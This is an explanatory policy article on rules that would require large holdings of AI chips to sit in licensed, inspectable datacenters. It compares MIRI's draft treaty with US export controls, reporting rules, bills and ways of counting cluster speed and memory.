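# Confining large stocks of AI chips to licensed datacenters, and what happens to chips already in use

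## What is a licensed-datacenter rule for AI chips, and why control where chips sit?

A licensed-datacenter rule requires anyone who holds more than a set amount of AI computing hardware to keep it in a facility that a public authority has licensed and can inspect. Smaller holdings may sit anywhere. No government enforces such a rule today. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit whose staff expect catastrophe if anyone uses present methods to build AI much smarter than people. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a model treaty for the United States, China and any other states that join. Its Article V gives each member 120 days to bring every large cluster of AI chips into facilities it has declared to an international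 inspectorate.

Suppose a company keeps three servers in a back room of its office, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips. The 24 chips are worth about $750,000 at 2025 prices. MIRI's draft sets the threshold at 16 H100s, so the company could not keep them there unsupervised. It would have to report the chips, then either open the room to inspectors as a declared facility or, more likely, ship the servers to a larger datacenter and have its engineers log in remotely. A company with a single eight-chip server would not have to do any of this.

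MIRI calls facilities "declared" where others call them "licensed". A declaration notifies an authority, while a licence is permission that the authority can refuse or withdraw. MIRI's facilities fall somewhere in between, because a government declares them but their operators are also under continuous monitoring and need approval each time chips move.

### Chips, operations and speed

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers called matrices. It does many of these multiplications at once. Nvidia's H100 and Google's TPU are examples. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to recognise today's AI chips by their matrix-multiplying circuits and their large amount of high-bandwidth memory, which is fast memory packaged with the processor. They concede that no sharp line divides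 AI chips from other advanced chips, so their draft relies on a cluster's total computing capacity.

One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. The size of a computing job, such as training a model, is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a machine is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Dividing the size by the speed gives the time the job takes. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) treat total training FLOP as a rough proxy for what a trained model can do, and FLOP/s as a measure of how much training a cluster could support.

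The H100-equivalent is a unit of computing speed. One H100 performs about 989 trillion FLOP/s when each number takes up 16 bits and roughly twice as many when each takes up 8, so a definition has to specify the format. Other chips count in proportion to their speed, which lets a regulator add different kinds of chips together. The company's three servers come to 24 H100-equivalents, or 23.7 quadrillion FLOP/s. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft puts a single H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, and 16 H100s at about the capacity of a well-funded university lab's cluster.

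### A cap on training and a limit on location

A location rule limits where AI chips may sit, whatever they are doing, while a training-run cap limits the computation that may go into one model. MIRI's draft contains both. Article IV bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²², and Article V covers the chips. Either rule could exist without the other, and the case for having both starts with what a government can observe.

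Governments can see AI hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that large training runs need physical facilities that draw a great deal of power, and governments can keep advanced chips from particular buyers. The chip supply chain also has choke points that software lacks. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates them, and TSMC depends on machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes.

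A training run, by contrast, is hard to see from outside unless somebody reports it. Ansari found that the European Union's AI Act, an American executive order revoked in January 2025 and Britain's voluntary scheme all relied on developers' own figures. Self-reporting may be enough for developers who mean to comply, but it doesn't help with a cluster the authority doesn't know about, because nobody can audit that cluster's logs.

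The location rule is easier to check than a rule about what chips are used for. Finding out whether a chip is doing forbidden training takes access, expertise and usually a cooperative owner. One visit is enough to establish that 24 H100s are in an unlicensed office, and under the rule their presence there is already a violation. Scher and colleagues find a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which states declare their production facilities and may not carry on certain activities anywhere else.

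Small holders can stay outside the system because a forbidden run would take them too long to be practical. Sixteen H100s, working in 8-bit arithmetic at half their capacity, perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Scher and colleagues calculate that these chips would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring starts, and two years to reach 10²⁴, where the ban starts.

The location rule works only while small holdings of chips stay unconnected and training needs as much computation as it does now. The draft by Scher and colleagues defines a cluster in a way that is meant to cover small sets of chips that their owners link over fast networks. The location rule does not itself guard against better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the FLOP needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold every year, so their draft restricts research as well as hardware.

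Scher and colleagues argue that the rule should cover chips people already own, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Manufacturers produce chips so fast that a rule for new chips alone would soon cover most of the world's computing power, but it would leave the older chips unmonitored. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, a thousand hidden H100s would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under twelve days, whatever their share of the world's stock. They also don't trust voluntary registration, because some owners would refuse and the United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding chips.

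They admit that gathering chips into known places would give a state a new means of control over its own companies and citizens, because it would know where every large cluster is and could switch it off. They answer that superintelligence would concentrate power far more in the hands of whoever built it first. That will persuade readers who already expect superintelligence on the current course. Readers who doubt it will see the same risk but a smaller benefit.

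### Three tasks

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) builds on MIRI's draft and divides the enforcement of such an agreement into three jobs. It starts from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break the agreement must be under control.

- Keep monitored chips from breaking the rules. Inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared jobs all serve this purpose. The task succeeds if no monitored facility violates the agreement.
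- Bring new chips into monitored facilities. Authorities follow each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to its installation, and they succeed if no new holding above the threshold ends up elsewhere.
- Find existing chips. Owners' declarations should bring in most of them when the agreement starts, which leaves detection to deal with whatever owners conceal. Success means that no existing holding above the threshold stays unknown.

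The company's three servers fall under the search for existing chips until the company reports them, and are then supervised as monitored chips.

Some of these tasks are easier because they have a fallback. Inspectors can cut a monitored facility's power if they cannot tell what it is doing, and governments can halt production at a factory if nobody can track its output. Neither option works for a cluster that nobody has found, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for existing chips to be the first task to fail as the threshold drops. That search needs to succeed only once, though, if the tracking of new chips works, because no more chips can then go missing. They assess only technical feasibility, and only for AI accelerators. They leave out law, commerce and national sovereignty, any of which could stop a scheme sooner.

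### What the owner keeps

Article V governs where chips are located and who may inspect them, without changing who owns them. A large datacenter may stay where it is, under private ownership, as long as monitors can confirm that it does only permitted work, such as running older models. Smaller clusters may have to move to a larger site, where their owners can keep using them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not consider this much of a burden, since cloud computing customers already use machines they never see. That reasoning is fair for a company that could just as well have rented, but less so for one that bought its own servers specifically to keep its data in the building.

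The owner does lose some discretion. Any transfer of AI chips requires 14 days' notice and approval, and a broken chip counts as a working one until officials certify its destruction. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States might consolidate chips under the Takings Clause of its constitution, which lets the government seize private property for public purposes if it pays compensation. The rest of the article does not depend on this suggestion.

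### Supervision built into the chip

The main alternative leaves chips where they are and builds supervision into the hardware. Ansari rated the readiness of 20 hardware mechanisms and describes three designs for a chip that meters its own arithmetic.

One design spreads thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip, each of which lets work through only while a licensed allowance lasts. Ten thousand of these circuits, with under 40,000 transistors each, would use less than 1 percent of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. Another design adds a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure, which monitors everything entering or leaving the AI chip. The cheapest design reuses the performance counters already in H100s. Ansari thinks this design is the weakest against a hostile owner, because engineers built the counters for debugging and anyone with access to the firmware,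 the chip's built-in control software, can reach them.

If one of these worked against a determined owner, the case for moving chips would be much weaker. Scher and colleagues agree, calling centralisation the only feasible option short of destroying existing chips because present chips contain so little security. They object to on-chip supervision partly because of the time needed to develop it. They rely on a 2024 report by Onni Aarne and colleagues at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It estimated that mechanisms able to withstand a capable state that tries to cheat but fears exposure would take two to five years to develop, while weaker versions might take months.

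The rest of the objection concerns chips already sold. A new design doesn't change them, and their owners can decline a firmware update. Scher and colleagues think engineers could retrofit old chips in one to two years if the authorities were already tracking them. So on MIRI's account, location control comes first, and on-chip supervision may later reduce the need for it.

Metering has changed little in 2026. In April, Ansari still described it as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype. Ansari cited an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, with four more years before enough chips include metering.

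Location checks have advanced faster. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, and the chip replies with an authenticated identity. Nothing travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance. If the reply arrives within a thousandth of a second, the chip is no more than 150 kilometres away.

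In September *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, judged this kind of ping the best available method when backed by physical inspections. It calls the cost feasible but not trivial and warns of significant shortcomings. Nvidia's position has shifted too. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, says the company's representatives told him privately that it could build the tracking a pending bill calls for (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). On 30 November Nvidia went further, saying publicly that it will require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool customers use to prove the identity and location of their processors (Stanciuc, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, 2026).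 The tool already covers more than 100,000 datacenter chips.

All of this is aimed at smuggling. A ping that places a chip in Malaysia shows that it is outside China, which is enough to settle an export question. But the ping can't distinguish a licensed datacenter from an office across town, and it doesn't show what the chip computes. Under a location rule, pings would be useful for checking a declared address, though inspectors would still have to visit.

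### The main proposals

MIRI's draft aims to delay superintelligence until people can build it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), wants to prevent the development of both superintelligence and human-level general AI. *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, aims to prevent catastrophe from the most advanced AI by licensing large training runs and large clusters. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a "pause button" to temporarily halt training above a chosen size. They would combine limits inside the chip with tracking, export controls and production quotas.

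Koopmanschap, who also worked on the pause button, and Barten compared these four with four studies of verification methods. Of the eight, only MIRI's draft would gather chips into monitored facilities. Aguirre and *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti's group, would license clusters by speed and keep a registry of chip locations, but their licensing thresholds are far higher than MIRI's, at roughly 1,000 H100s for Aguirre and 100 for *A Narrow Path*. The company with 24 chips in its back room would need a declared facility under MIRI's draft but no cluster licence under either of the others.

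## Which existing laws and bills come closest to such a rule?

The laws closest to a licensed-datacenter rule regulate the sale of chips abroad, their buyers, datacenters' customers or training runs, rather than where chips are kept. Most are American, because American firms design most AI chips and American export law still applies to a chip after it leaves the country. These laws offer much more guidance on vetting buyers than on handling chips already in use.

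Export rules measure chips in Total Processing Performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 has a TPP of 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so a trigger of 12 million TPP is roughly 760 H100s.

### Reporting a cluster

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 came closest to a register of AI hardware. It directed the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" to report its existence, location and computing power (Federal Register, 2023). Because the order covered possession, it applied to clusters that were already running. The order required only reporting, so owners who complied could keep their chips anywhere without permission.

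Until Commerce wrote its own definition, the order's duty applied to any cluster whose machines sat in a single datacenter, were connected to one another over links of more than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second for training. The order did not specify a number format, so the duty could have started at about 101,000 H100s if operations were counted in 16-bit arithmetic, or at about half as many in 8-bit arithmetic.

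In September 2024 Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office that runs export controls, proposed a permanent version. It covers links of more than 300 gigabits per second, up from 100 in the order (Federal Register, 2024; Mayer Brown, 2024). Summaries often confuse the two speeds. The higher threshold would have excluded a large cluster on 200-gigabit links. BIS also dropped the single-datacenter condition, so the proposal would have covered a fast cluster spread over several buildings.

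The proposal was less clear than the order about whether owners had to report existing clusters. BIS wrote in the introduction that companies that had already developed large clusters would have to report. But the operative clause lists "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster, and an owner does each of those once. A company that had finished building a year earlier and changed nothing since could have argued that it had nothing to declare. A location rule would be clearer if it used the order's verb, "possess".

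The reporting requirements were light. Owners would email BIS a report every quarter on their plans for the next six months, and would then have 30 days to answer its questions. After one report, they would have to file for seven more quarters, even if only to confirm that nothing had changed. BIS expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies and to take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. The questions it listed are about how a company trains its models, who holds their weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and how the models did in safety tests. The list leaves out the location and size of the cluster, which the order had specifically called for, though BIS kept the right to ask about other things.

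The legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950. As BIS cited it in 2024, the act let the president demand information from industry by regulation or subpoena and inspect a company's "premises or property" to obtain it. BIS had already used these powers in January 2024 to send a compulsory survey to developers of the largest models. The US government therefore had a power to enter datacenters without a new AI law, but permanent monitoring goes well beyond an industrial survey, and a court might not accept that the act covers it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Commerce never finalised the rule.

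### The AI Diffusion framework

A week before Biden left office, BIS published a far more ambitious scheme, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It required a licence to export an advanced AI chip to any user in any country, or to transfer one between owners inside a foreign country. It covered chips rated at 4,800 TPP or more, about a third of an H100's rating, and some slower ones that pack their computing power into a small area. Exceptions largely determined which of these exports and transfers actually needed a licence.

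Companies based in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories could keep buying without a licence. Each had to sign a certificate once, promising among other things not to rent outsiders enough computing power to train the most advanced models. For buyers whose deliveries reached 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s, the exporter had to send the certificate to BIS. The existing strict controls still applied to China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo.

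Buyers everywhere else came under quotas. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, each country was allowed 790 million TPP, roughly 50,000 high-end chips, and a government could double this by reaching an agreement with Washington. The Bureau of Industry and Security set the allowance for 2025 to 2027 and counted only shipments made after the rule took effect, so chips already in a country did not count against it.

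Small orders were exempt from the licence requirement and the national quota. A single customer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s. The customer had to certify that it was under the limit, and the exporter had to pass the certificate to BIS within 30 days. The exemption capped yearly purchases rather than total holdings, so a buyer could have collected about 5,100 H100s over three years without ever applying for a licence. A location rule depends on how many chips are held at one site, so it could not use this kind of exemption.

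The framework's approved end-users are the closest equivalent to licensed facilities in any of these texts. BIS had opened the status to datacenters in October 2024, and the January rule split it into two types. Companies based in the allied countries could apply for "universal" approval, and companies based elsewhere, except in the embargoed countries and Macau, could apply for "national" approval. National approval came with a much larger allowance. *Computational Resource Control*, from the Indian defence think tank MP-IDSA, reproduces the schedule, which rises to a cumulative 5.06 billion TPP by 2027, or about 320,000 H100s.

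In return, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted operators to accept "concrete, verifiable, and robust security measures". These conditions had a narrower purpose than the ones in MIRI's draft. BIS wanted to keep chips from being diverted and model weights from being stolen, and an operator who managed both could train nearly anything. BIS also had to work out which companies to bind, as any regulator that licenses facilities will, because one company may own a datacenter, another may guard it and a third may own the servers inside.

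BIS planned to list the approved companies in the export regulations so that suppliers would know whom they could ship to. According to *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES*, a notice for people who file export declarations, a company with national approval could choose to list either its corporate address or the physical address of the datacenter. The list therefore would not necessarily have shown where the chips were.

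The framework's reasoning is close to MIRI's, though its aim is different. BIS described a strategy based on where large clusters and model weights are physically located, and it placed no new restrictions on remote use through applications and programming interfaces. Chips would be concentrated in vetted places, and people could use them from anywhere.

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. The law firm Gibson Dunn had told clients that January, in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), that the concerns behind it would still motivate Trump administration officials. That has proved about half right, since the worldwide licence is gone but BIS still wants to know who is using large foreign clusters.

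### What replaced it

The replacement took 18 months and came in several parts. From January 2026, BIS reviewed some sales to China case by case, including sales of Nvidia's H200. *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, by the law firm Baker McKenzie, lists customer checks and safeguards on remote access among the conditions.

In March, press reports described a draft that would have brought back worldwide licensing, with tiers divided at 1,000 and 200,000 chips. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* reported that Commerce denied it was reviving the Diffusion rule. The rule that BIS published in November dropped the worldwide licence and instead requires licences for particular countries and customers.

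The only outright protection for chips already in place came in BIS guidance from May 2026. BIS said that chips for companies based in China or another embargoed country still needed a licence, but that "bona fide operators" of datacenters could keep using, storing and servicing the chips they had until further notice. This is a form of grandfathering, in which existing holders get easier terms than newcomers. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out that BIS neither defined a bona fide operator nor gave a timeline. Operators therefore could not be sure whether they qualified or how long the permission would last.

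The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, is the closest thing now in force to a licence attached to a datacenter. It requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a datacenter in any country if they know it will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The rule exempts online retailers' and social networks' recommendation systems. Its text refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", which an executive order has made the official term.

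"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP of computing power supplied to those customers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A Norwegian datacenter with 5,000 H100s would be under the line if it rented 500 of them to Chinese companies, and over it if it rented 800. BIS adds together sites that are networked to work as one, so an operator can't get under the line by splitting the work between two linked buildings.

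The rule also applies after chips are delivered. If the Norwegian operator had no Chinese customers when it bought the chips and later rents 800 of them to a Chinese company, the change of use requires a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, this is true even if the owner took no part in the original sale.

Datacenters that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Those that don't will "face future export restrictions". This is the best existing precedent for a conversion deadline, and it is close to the 120 days in MIRI's draft. BIS is threatening to restrict the supply of new chips, which matters much less to an operator that has all the chips it wants than to one that plans to expand. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable. The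 comment period runs until 19 January 2027.

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. A Brazilian firm that wanted the three eight-chip servers from the earlier example would now generally need its supplier to obtain a licence, but a firm that bought the same servers last year can keep them.

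### Bills before Congress

The Chip Security Act comes closest to a register of chips. As introduced in May 2025, it would require exporters to fit advanced chips with a way to verify their location before shipping them abroad. It would also let the Commerce Department keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. Chips already abroad would enter such a record only if someone re-exported them or Commerce sought them out. The record would not cover chips in American datacenters, since the bill deals with exports.

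The three main bills on frontier AI regulate models and the companies that develop them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares the three. The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator inside the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would station government evaluators inside AI companies. This is the closest any of the three comes to on-site supervision, but the evaluators would be there because of the company's models, not its stock of chips. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months, giving existing companies time to adjust.

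The datacenter moratorium proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would slow the growth of the chip stock by restricting new datacenter construction, but it offers no model for licensing datacenters already filled with chips.

### Registers built for other purposes

The European Union registers datacenters because of their energy use. Under its Energy Efficiency Directive and a 2024 regulation, operators of new and existing sites with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment report to a European database every year. The reports include each site's location, power demand, and electricity and water consumption. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so a site containing only these servers would reach the threshold at around 400 H100s.

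This database would give a chip regulator little more than a useful list of datacenter addresses. It does not separate AI clusters from ordinary web hosting, and nobody has to report which processors a datacenter contains. The public sees only national and European totals.

China requires companies that rent out datacenter space and servers to hold a telecommunications permit. The permit covers the rental service, so a company that runs its own chips in its own building does not need one. In 2025 the industry ministry published a plan to give publicly available computing resources standard identifiers, so that customers could find and combine them. The plan is more like a catalogue than a control, but such a catalogue would make it easier for a government to build a register.

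### How the instruments compare

| Instrument | Attaches to | Size trigger | Chips already in place | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, cluster reports (2023) | Owner of a cluster | 10²⁰ operations per second in one datacenter, links over 100 Gbit/s (50,000 to 100,000 H100s) | Owner reports them | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Commerce's reporting proposal (2024) | Owner of a cluster, developer of a model | More than 10²⁰ operations per second, links over 300 Gbit/s, any number of sites | Unclear | Commerce never finalised it |
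| AI Diffusion framework (2025) | Export sale and buyer | Any chip from 4,800 TPP; small orders exempt up to about 1,700 H100s a year | Outside the quotas; a licence for resale | BIS never enforced it and rescinded it on 19 November 2026 |
| BIS rule on remote access (2026) | Datacenter supplying Chinese companies | 12 million TPP supplied (about 760 H100s) | 90 days to get a licence | In force |
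| BIS licences for five countries (2026) | Export sale | Any advanced AI chip | Owner keeps them | In force |
| Chip Security Act | Exported chip | None by number of chips | Outside until re-export | Bill |
| EU datacenter database (2024) | Facility | 500 kilowatts | Operator reports the site | In force |

### Which parts have a legal model

A drafter could assemble much of a licensed-datacenter rule from these texts. The 2023 order has a duty to report clusters, including those already running, along with their location and power. The approved end-user scheme shows how to approve operators that meet security conditions and publish their names. The November rule has a way to count linked sites together, a deadline for existing operators, and a control that still applies after resale. The Defense Production Act also provided a statutory basis for inspections.

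The American reporting duty and the export licences have never applied to the same owner. The duty covered domestic clusters but didn't require owners to get permission. Export licences are required only when a chip crosses a border or changes hands abroad. Under these rules, a company in Ohio can buy 24 H100s, or 24,000, from an American supplier without a licence. Export law can't be extended to cover such a company, so a domestic location rule would almost certainly need a new statute.

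None of these measures makes an owner move chips out of a building where they are lawfully running, or supervises what the chips compute. The November rule depends on who the customer is, and the 2023 order relied on self-reporting. The lowest size threshold that any of these export rules sets for a datacenter is about 760 H100s, nearly fifty times the 16 in MIRI's draft, so governments have no experience of licensing the small clusters that such a rule would mostly cover.

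The available penalties are also poorly suited to such a rule. BIS can cut off an operator's next shipment, which matters to a cloud company that is still growing but would have little effect on a university that bought its cluster three years ago and can't afford another.

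## What counts as one holding of chips?

A limit of 16 H100-equivalents can't be applied until the drafters decide which chips to add together. Suppose a company keeps three servers with eight H100s each in its back room and a fourth at a branch in another city. If inspectors count by room, the back room has 24 H100s, which need a declared facility. If they count by server, each has only eight, which is under the limit. If they count by owner, the company has 32.

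### Four ways to add chips up

The easiest rule to enforce adds up the chips in one place. An inspector can walk through the building and count them, and the owner can't change the total without moving hardware. Drafters still have to decide how large a place can be, and American export law has used a volume. Its definition of a supercomputer, quoted in KPMG (2022), requires at least 100 petaFLOPS (100 thousand trillion operations per second) of 64-bit computing within 41,600 cubic feet, about the size of a hall 20 metres square with a three-metre ceiling. A volume is precise, but an operator can get round it by spreading the racks out. For a limit as low as 16 chips, which fit in a single rack, "the same building" works nearly as well.

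Adding up everything one owner holds would catch a firm that scatters its chips among branches, without combining the holdings of two unrelated firms that rent space in the same hall. But owners can set up subsidiaries or lease their chips, so the regulator has to find out who controls whom. It also has to decide whether a customer who rents a thousand H100s by the hour holds them. Ownership is also a poor guide to danger, because ten servers with ten owners in one hall can do more together, once cabled, than ten servers with one owner in ten cities.

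Chips that train one model together must continually exchange partial results, and slow links leave them waiting. President Biden's 2023 order accordingly counted machines together only if they shared a datacenter and were joined by fast links. But links are easier to alter than buildings. An operator can unplug a cable or cap a switch's speed before an inspection and reverse the change the same evening.

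A rule could instead count all chips working on the same job as one holding. This comes closest to what the drafters care about, since spreading its chips across sites doesn't make a dangerous training run safe. It is also the hardest test to apply, because an inspector who finds a running server has to learn what it is computing and for whom, and both can change by the hour.

### What MIRI's definition covers

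Scher and colleagues use three of these tests and leave out ownership. Their draft covers any set of AI chips or networked cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either speed (253,184 TPP) or accelerator memory (1,280 GB). Chips count as networked if any of the following is true:

- They are physically co-located. Scher and colleagues don't define the phrase, but their examples include three eight-chip H100 servers "residing in the same building".
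- The bandwidth between separate machines adds up to more than 25 Gbit/s.
- Somebody has networked them to perform workloads together, however slow the link.

Servers count as one cluster if they are co-located or if the bandwidth between them is high enough, even if they have never exchanged data or worked on the same job. Two university departments with 12 H100s each, in buildings joined by a 100 Gbit/s campus network, would together hold one cluster of 24 even if neither knew about the other's machines.

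According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the drafters chose 25 Gbit/s to be slower than the links between AI servers and faster than almost any internet connection outside a datacenter. For comparison, the network ports on Nvidia's DGX B200, an eight-chip server, run at up to 400 Gbit/s each. Scher and colleagues do not specify whether to count the capacity of the connections or the traffic they carry. Ten offices that each have a 10 Gbit/s internet line have 100 Gbit/s between them, even though very little traffic may pass from one office to another.

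The opening phrase, "any set of AI chips", is also too broad. Read literally, it covers any 17 H100s on earth, whoever owns them, which makes the three conditions redundant. Scher and colleagues plainly don't intend this, since Article V lets stocks below the limit stay where they are, provided nobody aggregates them, networks them or rotates them among sites to defeat monitoring. "Any co-located or networked set" would be closer to their meaning.

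### How to count speed

MIRI's draft measures speed in TPP, as the export rules do. The technical notes to export entry 3A090 set out the calculation, and BIS rewrote that entry in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The formula is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

where MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps a chip performs each second, in trillions. Each step is one multiplication and one addition, hence the 2. An H100 manages 494.5 MacTOPS on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824.

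A cluster's TPP is the sum of its chips' TPP. Exporters add up TPP the same way on their licence applications, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the American regulations. The sum doesn't account for slow links between chips, so it overstates what a loosely connected cluster can do, but anyone with an inventory of the chips can calculate it.

Weighting operations by their bit length keeps a chip's TPP steady when it runs faster at lower precision. An H100 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit, but each 8-bit operation counts for half as much, so its TPP stays the same to within rounding.

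Owners could easily overstate their holdings by a factor of two. Nvidia advertises the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, but that figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. The formula uses the speed without sparsity, which is half as high according to a footnote in Nvidia's data sheet. A university that used the advertised figure would declare its eight H100s as 16.

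The draft's cap on training runs counts FLOP differently, either as 16-bit equivalents or in the format the developer used, whichever gives the higher number, so an 8-bit operation counts in full. Sixteen H100s have the same TPP in both formats but approach the cap twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, at 31.7 quadrillion operations per second instead of 15.8. The estimate that 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP assumes 8-bit arithmetic at half capacity. In 16-bit arithmetic, they would need about 15 days.

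For the newest chips, multiplying operations per second by bit length no longer gives about the same TPP in every format. Scan's *NVIDIA DGX Rubin NVL8*, a reseller's page for an eight-chip server from Nvidia's Rubin generation, lists 32 petaFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic and 140 in 8-bit, more than four times as many. The server therefore counts as 32 H100-equivalents by the 16-bit figure and 71 by the 8-bit figure. MIRI's draft defines an H100-equivalent as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second "or" a TPP of 15,824, which works only while the two agree. Two Rubin chips exceed the limit on the 8-bit count, but it takes four on the 16-bit count. Drafters could remove the doubt by using the highest TPP a chip reaches in any format, though the rule would then cover more small owners.

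### Why memory counts too

The first version of MIRI's definition counted only speed. That version was still online in June 2026 as *Article II* on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book on superintelligence by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

Memory matters because the chips that train a model have to hold its weights. A site with a lot of memory can work on a large model even if its chips are fairly slow. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, MIRI researcher Robi Rahman found that a limit on speed alone left a gap, because a determined developer could spread a banned training run over many small sites that each stayed below the limit.

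The draft already outlawed such a run, since the sites would be working together, but that was hard to prove. If inspectors found one small site, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger. But inspectors can check a memory limit at a single site without knowing about the others.

Rahman estimates that the memory test would raise the cost of a hidden 10²⁵ FLOP run by roughly half and that the developer would need about five times as many sites to train a model of equal quality. Each extra site means more purchases to conceal and more technicians who might report the run. MIRI had estimated in April that the cost would nearly double. Both figures rest on a simulator that Rahman fitted to published experiments with much smaller models and far fewer sites, and he warns that the numbers become uncertain at the largest scales.

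Even if the estimate is right, a 50 percent surcharge would hardly deter a government that had decided to cheat, and Rahman doesn't claim it would. He rates the memory test as moderately effective against both states and private groups, and values it mainly because a larger operation is easier for whistleblowers and investigators to find.

MIRI's April post describes the limit as 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, but the definition uses the term "accelerator memory", which would also include the cheaper memory on home graphics cards. Rahman assumes that rendering farms are exempt because they use the cheaper kind, but a large farm might not be exempt under the current wording.

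### Which servers are over the line?

The table applies both limits to hardware on the market. A system is covered if either count exceeds 16.

| System | Speed without sparsity | H100-equivalents by speed | Accelerator memory | H100s by memory | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-chip H100 server | 7.9 petaFLOPS, 16-bit | 8 | 640 GB | 8 | No |
| Eight-chip H200 server | 8 petaFLOPS, 16-bit | 8 | 1,128 GB | 14 | No |
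| Eight-chip AMD MI300X server | 10.5 petaFLOPS, 16-bit | 10.6 | 1,536 GB | 19 | Yes, by memory |
| 32 Google TPU v6e chips | 29.4 petaFLOPS, 16-bit | 30 | 1,024 GB | 13 | Yes, by speed |
| Eight-chip B200 server | 36 petaFLOPS, 8-bit | 18.2 | 1,440 GB | 18 | Yes, by both |
| GB200 NVL72 rack | 180 petaFLOPS, 16-bit | 182 | 13,400 GB | 168 | Yes, by both |

The memory test matters for chips like AMD's MI300X, which has 192 GB of memory, more than twice the H100's 80 GB, but is only about a third faster. A server with eight of them was exempt under the first definition but is covered under the current one. The Google chips are fast for the memory they carry, so a limit on memory alone would miss them. The H200, which the think tank IFP calls "essentially a memory-heavy version of the H100 chip", is as fast as the H100, so a count of speed alone can't distinguish them. Eight H200s come close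 to the memory limit but don't exceed it, based on the specifications in the server vendor SabrePC's *NVIDIA HGX Solutions*.

The GB200 NVL72 is a single cabinet in which 72 chips work as one machine. Nvidia advertises 360 petaFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic with sparsity, so the count starts from the 180 petaFLOPS available without sparsity. That is more than ten times the limit, and no plausible way of counting would exempt the cabinet.

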